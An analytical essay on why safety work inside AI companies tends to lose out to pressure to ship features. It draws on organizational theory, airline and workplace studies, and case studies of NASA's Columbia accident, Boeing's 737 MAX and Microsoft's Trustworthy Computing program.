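# How safety work inside AI companies holds up against pressure to ship features

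## Why safety work and shipping conflict inside a company

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do safety work, which covers the testing, safeguards, security, alignment research and review meant to prevent harm from a model or product. They also compete to release models and features before their rivals do. Shipping pressure is any push to release sooner or with more features, and it can come from rivals, customers, investors or the company's own managers. Safety work and feature development use the same engineers, computing time and weeks before a launch, so more for one often means less for the other. Airlines, space agencies and software makers faced this conflict long before AI companies did, and organizational researchers have studied it since at least the 1960s.

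### Who does the safety work and who decides on a release

Safety work at an AI company includes several jobs. Evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons. Red teams attack the models to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Engineers build filters and monitoring systems. Security staff protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Alignment researchers study how to make models do what their developers intend. Many larger firms also have "responsible AI" staff, who work mostly on fairness, privacy and similar problems in products.

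Few of these people decide whether a product goes out. Top executives usually make that decision for major models. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided. Anthropic's equivalent policy that year gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. People lower in the company decide on smaller launches, on schedules that product teams set.

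Estimates of how many people do this work are rough. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. The number ranges from two or three people at xAI to around 200 at OpenAI. It is unclear which jobs the count includes. Alignment research and policing user abuse are different jobs, and an engineer who spends a third of the week on safeguards may not be counted. The figure supports the claim that dedicated safety staff are a small minority, but it doesn't show whether 3.4% is too few, because a small group with the power to stop a launch may matter more than a large one without it.

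### How safety work loses ground

Richard Cyert and James March gave one of the earliest explanations in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They saw a company as a coalition of groups whose goals are never fully compatible. *Content and process* (2023), a review of this line of research, describes how managers cope by attending to goals in sequence. They work on the goal furthest below an acceptable level, and once it recovers they turn to the next. This reduces conflict and saves effort because nobody has to weigh the goals against each other, but it makes decisions somewhat worse.

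In a product launch, this means that managers whose release is late will work on the release and turn to safety only when the schedule looks secure. If a rival's new model then resets the schedule, they may not get to safety at all. In later tests, poor results on a lower-priority goal likewise tended to prompt action only when a higher-priority goal was going well. Cyert and March also pointed to slack, meaning resources beyond what a company needs for its immediate operations. With enough slack, a company can fund both goals and put off choosing between them. A safety team that depends on slack is therefore vulnerable when money or computing time runs short.

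Sequential attention does not explain why shipping so often comes first. Part of the reason is that managers can count shipped features. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has reason to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the test does not measure.

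In the model, a worker chooses a set of efforts *t*, one for each task. The employer sees only noisy measurements of the results and pays a wage with a fixed part and a rate α for each measured result. The best contract for the two together maximizes

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where B is the benefit to the employer, C the cost of the effort to the worker, r the worker's dislike of risk and Σ the noise in the measurements. The worker, however, picks *t* by looking only at pay and personal cost. Suppose the tasks draw on one pool of attention. A higher rate for one task then pulls attention from the others. If prevention is so hard to measure that paying for it would amount to a lottery, its rate falls to zero, and any bonus on features works against it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can then be the best contract, even when good measures of the other task exist. That result needs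 workers who will put in a reasonable effort without a bonus.

Their second remedy is to split the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest on flatter pay. This is the economist's case for a separate safety team. The same model predicts that rewarding countable safety work, such as the number of tests run, would draw attention away from the rest of safety.

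Pay is only one of the pressures on safety work. The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen asked why serious accidents continued in industries with many rules and safeguards. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. The business fails past the first edge, the workload becomes unbearable past the second, and work becomes unsafe past the third. Management pushes staff away from the economic edge by asking for efficiency, and staff move themselves away from the workload edge by finding easier ways to do things. Both movements tend to lead to the safety edge, even if nobody intends it.

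Backup defenses can hide the drift. When a system has several layers of protection, a person who breaks one learns that nothing happens. The remaining safety margin depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen traced this pattern in the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and docking had each saved time or money locally, and no one making them could see the combined effect. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift he described in a computer simulation. This shows that his account is coherent, but a simulation built from his assumptions is weak evidence that real companies behave this way.

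Safety standards can drift even when people notice the danger and review it each time, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, had shown damage on earlier flights. In Vaughan's account, officials repeatedly acknowledged the danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review then compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted. Each step was small, but after several years NASA was accepting damage that its original standard would have ruled out.

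Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* attributes it to a mix of production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. This is a problem for anyone designing safeguards, because a review can take place on schedule, with honest participants, and still allow the standard to fall. The burden of proof also matters. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers that a launch was unsafe, and nobody required equally strong data that it was safe. Investigators found a similar acceptance of repeated damage behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

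The last mechanism, the capability trap, explains why a company that cuts prevention finds it so hard to restore. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. Managers who face a shortfall in output can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Working harder raises output at once, while improvement takes months to show results for a simple machine and possibly years for something as complex as product development. So managers ask for more output, and once staff can't work longer hours, they find the time by skipping maintenance, documentation and training. Output rises at first because the neglected process doesn't get worse right away. When it does, the shortfall returns larger than before, and staff have even less time for prevention.

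Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how much pressure helps. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* gives an example in which a manager needs six more hours of productive work per person each week and applies pressure. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the true gain from pressure by a factor of three. Promotions reinforce the error, because companies promote the people who rescue failing projects, and those people become the senior managers who decide what to reward. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would come to light first.

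### A worked example with 100 hours

In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 hours in each planning cycle, and each feature takes 10 hours. Managers count features, but nobody counts prevention, which means testing and fixing weak points before they cause trouble. Each hour of prevention the team skips adds two hours of repairs in the next cycle. If the team spends 20 hours on prevention, it faces 10 hours of repairs in the next cycle. With 10 hours of prevention it faces 30, and with none it faces 50.

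On flat pay, the team sensibly spends 20 hours on prevention, 10 on repairs and 70 on features. It ships seven features per cycle and could do so indefinitely. Then the company introduces a bonus of $1,000 per feature.

| Cycle | Prevention (hours) | Repairs (hours) | Features (hours) | Features shipped | Running total against the old plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 20 | 10 | 70 | 7 | 0 |
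| 1 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 7 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 5 | −3 |

In cycle 1, the team moves ten hours out of prevention and earns an extra $1,000. By cycle 2, repairs have risen to 30 hours. If the team kept its remaining ten hours of prevention, it would ship only six features, so it cuts those hours and ships seven. By cycle 3, it has no prevention time left to cut, half its time goes to repairs, and output is lower than at the start.

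Restoring prevention work lowers output at first. If the team restores 20 hours of prevention in cycle 5, it still has 50 hours of old repairs to do, so it ships three features. Output returns to seven features in cycle 6, but a manager who judges the change by cycle 5 will cancel it.

Each ten hours a team moves away from safety work earns it one bonus now and loses it two in the next cycle. A team that understood this and expected to face the consequences would refuse the trade. The bonus does harm when either condition fails, for instance because another team has to make the repairs, the manager has moved on, or nobody connects the repairs with the hours skipped earlier.

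A worse case, and the one that matters most for AI, is when the harm from skipped prevention falls on users or the public and never returns as repair work. The team can then drop prevention entirely, keep repairs at 10 hours and ship nine features in every cycle. By the company's own count, this is a lasting improvement. Neglected maintenance eventually hurts the factory that skipped it, but a company that skips tests for a rare and severe harm may see no effect on itself for years.

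Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job. Someone on flat pay would do the 20 hours of prevention, everyone else would keep the bonus, and output would stay at seven. This works only as long as nobody moves that person onto other work when a launch is late.

### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

These mechanisms are plausible, and some rest on careful case studies, but case studies of disasters select for failure. Airlines allow a broader comparison because their accidents, fleets and profits are all on record. Gaba and Greve (2019) asked how airlines respond when safety and profit conflict. They combined data on the aircraft each airline owned with accident records for airlines worldwide, focusing on accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. They checked whether the airline then sold aircraft to change its fleet, which is expensive because a carrier in that position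 usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium.

Less profitable airlines reacted more strongly than richer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if safety simply came after profit. Gaba and Greve report in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* that, among airlines with above-average safety records, low-profit carriers increased aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident and high-profit carriers by 29%. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable. They argue that an already weak airline may not survive another crash, so its managers treat safety as urgent, while a prosperous airline can survive a scandal.

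The finding is limited to fleet replacement, which top management decides on after a visible accident. The study does not measure daily prevention, the subject of the worked example. The two researchers note earlier evidence that safety records get worse when margins are thin, and suggest that executives may buy newer aircraft partly to make up for cuts elsewhere. Executives at a financially weak company could therefore respond strongly to an accident while its daily safety work gets worse.

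In records of large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that accidents were most frequent when an airline was close to its profit target and less frequent when it was far above or below it (reported in Dawn, 2015). Madsen suggests that managers close to a target pay less attention to everything else. In both studies, the response to danger depends on which goal managers feel is at stake at that moment, not simply on whether the company is rich or poor. For an AI company that believes falling behind a rival would put it out of business, the survival argument works against safety.

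In dozens of studies, researchers have surveyed employees about "safety climate", their shared perceptions of their employer's safety policies and practices, and compared the results with injury records. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled such studies and tested separately whether a good climate predicts fewer injuries later and whether past injuries predict a worse climate, two questions that earlier work had combined. At the level of whole groups and workplaces, injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) had found the opposite, with correlations of about 0.33 in size when researchers measured climate first and 0.22 when they measured injuries first. Clarke had not separated individual perceptions from those of the group, which may account for part of the difference.

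Even the larger of Clarke's correlations leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in injuries unexplained, so a good safety climate does not guarantee few injuries. Beus and colleagues also found that the link weakened as the period over which researchers counted injuries grew longer. Perceived management commitment was the most robust predictor of injuries among the components of safety climate, which gives some support to the idea that leaders' visible actions matter when safety requires them to give something up. However, these findings concern injuries to workers, who see the hazards themselves, whereas people who work at AI companies usually neither see nor suffer the harm that their products do to users.

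### What staff inside AI companies report

In interviews, responsible-AI staff describe much the same mechanisms. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners struggled with unclear accountability and misaligned incentives, and that their organizations mostly acted in response to outside pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) identified three obstacles. Product launches set the priorities, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Employees who raised problems also took a personal risk. The problem with metrics is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom had derived in theory three decades earlier.

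More recent research suggests the situation has improved a little. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of studies, found that nearly all of them mention weaker organizational support for responsible AI than for building and deploying systems. Work from 2024 and 2025 records more dedicated roles, but staffing still lags far behind core development. Practitioners often work to timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams set, which leaves them unrealistically little time for evaluation. Many meet resistance from leadership when their work would cost money or delay a launch. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for the weakening or sidelining of ethical concerns under competitive pressure.

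Interviews tend to give one side of this conflict, because people who feel ignored have a reason to talk and the executives who overruled them rarely give their account. A safety team that met no resistance may never have tried to stop anything. Interviews are therefore good evidence of how the pressure reaches staff, but much weaker evidence of how often it made a release worse.

### Arrangements that might protect safety work

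Companies and governments have tried a number of ways to make safety work survive when it costs something. Eight of them recur.

| Arrangement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Executive order | An instruction from the chief executive or another top manager that safety work takes priority over features |
| Release gate | A check that a product must pass before release or before its next stage |
| Veto | The power of a named person or body to stop a release, whether or not the product team agrees |
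| Independent group | A safety group whose budget, reporting line and careers do not depend on the managers whose work it reviews |
| Reserved resources | Staff, money or computing time for safety work that product managers cannot reassign |
| Written commitment | A statement, usually public, of what the company will do or refrain from doing under stated conditions |
| Board oversight | Review of safety decisions by directors, who can overrule or replace executives |
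| Outside enforcement | The power of a regulator, court, customer or other outsider to impose a cost when the company breaks a rule |

Most companies combine several of these, which matters because a release gate may only produce a report if no one can veto the release. Many gates also allow an exception, which is a recorded decision, with a named person responsible, to release a product that doesn't meet a safety requirement. Exceptions can keep a gate in use, since people tend to abandon an inflexible rule at the first emergency. But they can also start Vaughan's loop if each exception becomes the standard for the next.

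The theories disagree about whether safety work belongs in a separate group. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning favors a separate group for work that is hard to measure. Rasmussen expected the traditional separate safety organization to become obsolete. He argued that when regulators set safety goals and leave the methods to companies, safety becomes one criterion among others in ordinary operating decisions, and the people who make those decisions have to take responsibility for it. Both positions have some merit. A separate team keeps its time for safety work but may learn of a design too late to change it, while a team inside the product group learns of it early but answers to the manager who wants to ship.

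Rasmussen was also doubtful about campaigns for a better safety culture, because they work only while someone keeps resisting the pressure for efficiency. An executive order has the same weakness. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible, so that people know when they are near it. Error budgets, which halt new features once a service has used up an agreed amount of unreliability, are a software version of this idea. It is harder to apply to AI models because often nobody knows where the limit is.

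Unlike the other seven, outside enforcement can also bind a company's rivals. That matters a great deal if each company cuts corners mainly because it expects the others to, as models of racing between companies assume.

An arrangement can exist on paper and change nothing, so it takes evidence of four kinds to tell whether one works.

A delayed launch, a removed feature or a transfer of staff is evidence that safety work changed a release or a budget. Counting completed reviews doesn't show this, because a review that approves everything counts the same as one that stops a dangerous product.

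A rule is harder for a company to keep once it costs the company money. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a nonprofit's comparison of companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defense partnerships. People disagree about whether the bans were wise, but they did not last once there were customers for the banned uses.

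The capability trap quietly moves staff hours to other work, so a safety policy can stay word for word the same while the team that carries it out shrinks. Headcounts help show whether this has happened if they use the same definition over time. Even a safety team of constant size becomes a smaller share of a company that is growing quickly. According to Mentat, reports came out days after Olson's column that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total staff within the year.

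*Could outsiders check?* Staff under pressure hide problems from managers, as the engineers in the "liars club" did, and a company under pressure has similar reasons to hide them from the public. How much outsiders can check depends on whether they have only the company's own account, test results they can reproduce, or access to its models and records. Without reproducible results or some access to models and records, they have to take the company's word on the other three questions.

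## NASA and Boeing under schedule pressure

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing the seven astronauts aboard. Sixteen days earlier, during launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA had safety staff at every level, from headquarters to mission control. Boeing also had safety reviewers when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both organizations, the reviewers depended on the managers whose work they reviewed. Investigators later obtained e-mails, schedules and budgets that show the effects of that dependence in some detail.

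### The February 2004 date

In 2001, the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing support for it in the White House and Congress. To win back their confidence, NASA planned to complete the station's American core by launching a section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. According to the independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the date was realistic when managers first approved it. Then technical problems grounded the shuttles, and by late summer 2002 NASA needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Managers planned work over the holidays, arranged a third shift and cut back some tests. Headquarters sent out a screen saver that counted down to the date. In December 2002, the program managers thought a launch between March 19 and April 19 most likely, but they kept the February target.

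Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Board, said that every manager denied schedule pressure while every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). An executive who asked managers whether the schedule was affecting safety would have received a reassuring answer.

### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 damaged heat-shield tiles. Foam kept coming off the tank on later flights, but the shuttles landed safely, so engineers and managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. This shift was another case of what Vaughan had called the normalization of deviance.

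In October 2002, a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the external tank during a launch of Atlantis and hit part of a booster. Photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The Board found that managers had used this classification for every earlier loss they knew of from the same part of the tank. This time they assigned an "action" instead, due after the next launch, and later postponed it until after Columbia's flight. The rule for in-flight anomalies was still in force, but this decision kept it from applying to the foam loss.

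Safety staff took part in the review before the next flight but did little to stop the launch. The headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again. Its calculation left out several known losses and counted flights without usable pictures as having no foam loss. The Board put the real rate of loss at about one flight in ten. NASA's top safety official questioned the case for flying, and those present agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", but the shuttle still flew. Linda Ham, who later chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, attended the review and did not question the reasoning, though during Columbia's flight she called it "lousy" in an e-mail to her superior.

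### Three requests for pictures

Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Board traced three requests. The head of the photo analysts asked a shuttle manager in person, a contractor's manager telephoned the head of shuttle integration, and Rodney Rocha, who co-led the engineers assessing the damage, e-mailed a manager in his engineering directorate. Rocha's team went through engineering partly because no mission manager was directing its work, and shuttle managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than an operational need.

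On January 22, after the military had started looking for suitable cameras, Ham asked several managers whether any of them had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and Ham never asked the team analyzing the strike. NASA cancelled its request for pictures within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes from the time, Ham's reasons were that nothing could be done about any damage and that the program did not want to spend the resources.

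The engineers then had to show that the wing was unsafe without the pictures that might have shown the damage. They relied on a computer model tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, but the foam was about 400 times larger. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. A headquarters safety manager raised the possibility of getting pictures with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, who deferred to the shuttle managers. At the Board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew and judged that a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible.

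### A safety office that the program paid for

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put more weight on money and reporting lines than on the timidity or impatience of a few people. The shuttle program decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety office at each space center, so the reviewers' livelihoods depended on the program they reviewed. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official had safety duties for the center, the program and headquarters, and in one review had to assess his own activities. The safety staff lacked the means to run detailed analyses, so in a meeting they could either endorse the program's engineering or argue against people who nearly always knew more.

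After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programs. NASA created the office at headquarters in 1986, but safety work across the agency still depended on the programs and space centers for money. Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it. A 1999 review again found that the safety organization was not independent enough. NASA had accepted the new office, which cost little, but resisted transferring money and authority, which would have limited its program managers.

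Meanwhile, NASA had accumulated exceptions, which it calls waivers. The shuttle program listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA usually granted waivers because engineers could not redesign or replace the item.

### The independent technical authority

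The Board recommended taking control of technical requirements away from the people responsible for the schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. A new technical authority would set the shuttle's engineering standards, and only it could waive them. It would also be responsible for the hazard reports, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, shuttle managers could not have relabeled the foam loss of October 2002 themselves.

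The Board borrowed the model from organizations with good records. In SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program to prevent submarines from flooding, a program manager needs approval from both the technical authority and a separate compliance group to change a safety requirement. The Navy's reactor program had run more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and its director serves at least eight years, longer than most schedules. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies launches for the Air Force, reported a launch failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

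These comparisons are weaker than they look. The launch figures come from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the difference may be due to the Air Force buying better rockets or taking more care throughout. The Board also picked organizations because they had few accidents, so it could not say how many others with the same structure had failed. It had much stronger evidence of what went wrong at NASA than of what would fix it.

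### What NASA built, and how it fared

Gehman wanted the new system in place before the shock of the accident wore off. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that he told Congress cost and schedule pressures would return within 18 months, and that NASA should not then have to rely on top managers to step in. By spring 2005, NASA had designated an independently funded authority to enforce technical requirements and verify launch readiness, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). It had also set up an engineering and safety center with its own budget to carry out technical reviews. NASA's plan for the center left program managers responsible for safety.

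The original technical authority was a short-lived network of engineers with specific powers over requirements. After a new administrator arrived in 2005 and the shuttle had flown again, NASA moved the authority into its existing engineering organizations. This put it closer to both the daily work and the departments the Board had found too deferential.

Kestenbaum (2005), in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, reported that an independent task group found NASA had completed 12 of the 15 improvements the Board wanted before the next flight. Seven of the group's 26 members were less satisfied. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) warned that judging the items one at a time made NASA seem to have accomplished more than it had. They described "persistent cultural symptoms" and a loss of engineering rigor, according to Harwood (2005) in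 *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*. Another large piece of foam had just come off during the first flight after Columbia, narrowly missing the wing. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes how NASA again delivered a redesigned tank to the launch site before finishing the tests in 2006, although managers insisted they were willing to delay.

NASA lost no shuttle in the 22 flights between the Columbia accident and the end of the program in 2011, but this is weak evidence that flights had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

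In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station and had thruster trouble on the way. NASA sent it back empty that September and brought the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule the following March, which did some damage to Boeing's standing. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the decision was vindicated when Starliner had another propulsion failure on its return. But investigators reported in February 2026 that leaders had been "overly risk-tolerant", and NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026).

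NASA had also failed to class the flight as a serious mishap at the time. Isaacman blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track, ClickOrlando (2026) reported. At first the program that ran the flight investigated itself (EarthSky, 2026), an arrangement close to the one the Board had criticized in 2003. An independent investigation began in February 2025. In a statement published in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, Boeing has since described substantial technical corrections and cultural changes. NASA will not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the faults. According to NASA, its safety advisory panel's 2025 annual report still listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges.

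### Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has too few engineers to check every part of a new design. It therefore authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually and deal with them directly. Under the system Boeing has used since 2009, the company selected and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role during the 737 MAX years, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Boeing employees knew the aircraft well and could refuse approval, but they depended on the company for their pay and careers.

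Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model when it developed the 737 MAX, according to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020. The program's managers had a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new. One new feature was MCAS, software that could push the nose down based on a signal from a single sensor. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

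Boeing had asked these employees about pressure in an internal survey in 2016, during certification of the 737 MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered more than one aircraft, and the pressure they perceived may not have changed any approval. But the public relied on these employees to reject unsafe designs, and outsiders learned the figures only after both crashes. The FAA also had a problem with independence. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts on rudder-cable protection for the 737 MAX after Boeing objected.

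Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that required the FAA to approve each employee chosen for this role, prohibited interference with their work, and ordered a review by an expert panel. In February 2024, the panel made 53 recommendations and described a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other staff over safety culture. By then, Boeing had reorganized the reviewers' reporting lines, and the panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first.

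In May 2025, the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to do certification work on the agency's behalf. That September, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the reviewers who exercise this authority to sign off on a 737 MAX that the reviewer had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The same month, with the fines still pending, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

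### Whether reviewers should stand apart

Besides learning of a design too late to change it, a separate safety team may understand the project less well and be easy to ignore. NASA's history gives this objection some support. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. FlightGlobal reported that all nine members resigned in 2003 after the Board and Congress criticized the panel's lack of influence. The Board found that system safety had too little effect on design because NASA had separated it from mainstream engineering. Independent reviewers may also withhold approval too often, since a delay doesn't hurt them, and product engineers may decide that safety is somebody else's job, as Rasmussen worried.

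The usual reply is that reviewers can work inside a project while people outside it decide their pay and promotions. In the Navy's reactor program, the engineers in charge of the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate office to audit afterward. These engineers have the detailed knowledge that NASA's advisory panel lacked, and program managers do not control their funding, whereas Boeing controlled its reviewers' pay. Some proposals for AI companies, such as embedded assessors, use the same idea.

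This reply answers most of the objection about information, but inspectors may still grow too close to the people they inspect. The Board had this worry about quality inspectors placed inside the shuttle's processing department, and separate pay does not prevent it. The reactor program rotates key headquarters staff through field positions, which may help, although the rotation is meant to keep them familiar with operations. The Navy's record is also limited evidence for a company with competitors, because the Navy has no commercial rival trying to launch first.

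Reviewers also need money for their own tests. O'Connor deferred to the shuttle program even though he did not report to it, and the safety staff in the meetings had no analysis of their own with which to challenge the program's. After the accident, the Board paid for the experiment that NASA had not done, in which a block of foam was fired at a wing panel taken from a shuttle. The foam made a hole about 16 inches across.

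## Microsoft from 2002 to 2014 and the Trustworthy Computing program

Microsoft changed its security practices under pressure from customers, whereas NASA and Boeing changed their safety arrangements after fatal accidents and government investigations. In 2002, Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for about two months to look for security flaws. Over the next two years, it turned this effort into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), with a review before each release. Microsoft ran the program under the name Trustworthy Computing until it broke up the group responsible in 2014.

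### The worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. It got in through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server, which was running on many computers whose owners didn't need it. In September, another worm, Nimda, spread through e-mail, shared files and web pages.

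John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner told companies hit by both worms to stop using IIS immediately, advice Gartner seldom gave. One insurance underwriter was already charging clients up to 15% more if they used IIS. In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, a Microsoft spokesman called Pescatore's recommendation extreme and said IIS was as secure as its competitors.

John Gilligan, the US Air Force's chief information officer, also met senior Microsoft executives and warned that they could lose the Air Force as a customer (Acohido, *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft*, 2002). Gilligan later said the Air Force had been spending more on patching and fixing security flaws than on new products (Route Fifty, *Services demand security in enterprise deals*, 2005). Customers had been paying much of the cost of flaws that Microsoft had not prevented, so the company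 had little reason to consider that cost until it risked losing sales.

Microsoft already employed security staff, but they had little power. The Secure Windows Initiative began in 2000 with two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows. Steve Lipner, who took over the team in 2001, called this "completely naive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, and the team switched to training and advice. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handled flaws that outsiders reported, belonged to the marketing organization for Windows Server. Christopher Budd, who joined the center in 2001, recalls that product groups resisted fixing flaws so often that the staff kept a list of their excuses, including that nobody would find a flaw because nobody had found it so far (BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo*).

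The idea of halting development came from a product team. In late 2001, the developers of part of .NET, Microsoft's new platform for writing programs, stopped all other work until they had removed enough security flaws to feel comfortable shipping. Between one and two thousand people took part. In *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner said his team drew up a similar plan for Windows in December and got senior managers to approve it. This was before Bill Gates's memo, but Lipner said that security reviews in every development group would not have happened without the wider initiative Gates announced.

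### What the Gates memo ordered

On January 15, 2002, Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, told all full-time employees in a memo that Trustworthy Computing was the company's highest priority and that computing should become as available, reliable and secure as electricity. Whenever staff had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security." If a feature might compromise someone's privacy, they had to solve that problem first. He also promised intensive security reviews in the Windows division and then throughout the company. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full memo with an introduction that suggested it might be a public relations smokescreen.

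The memo was an executive order, but Gates did not specify who would decide whether a product was secure enough or what would happen to a team that shipped one that wasn't. It was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002), the analyst Michael Cherry gave it a better chance of success than the first two because it came from the top executive and covered every product group. According to Budd, it ended the resistance inside the company that had made his colleagues' work so hard. He isn't a neutral witness, since he describes himself as one of the memo's beneficiaries, but he also says that carrying it out went better in some periods than in others.

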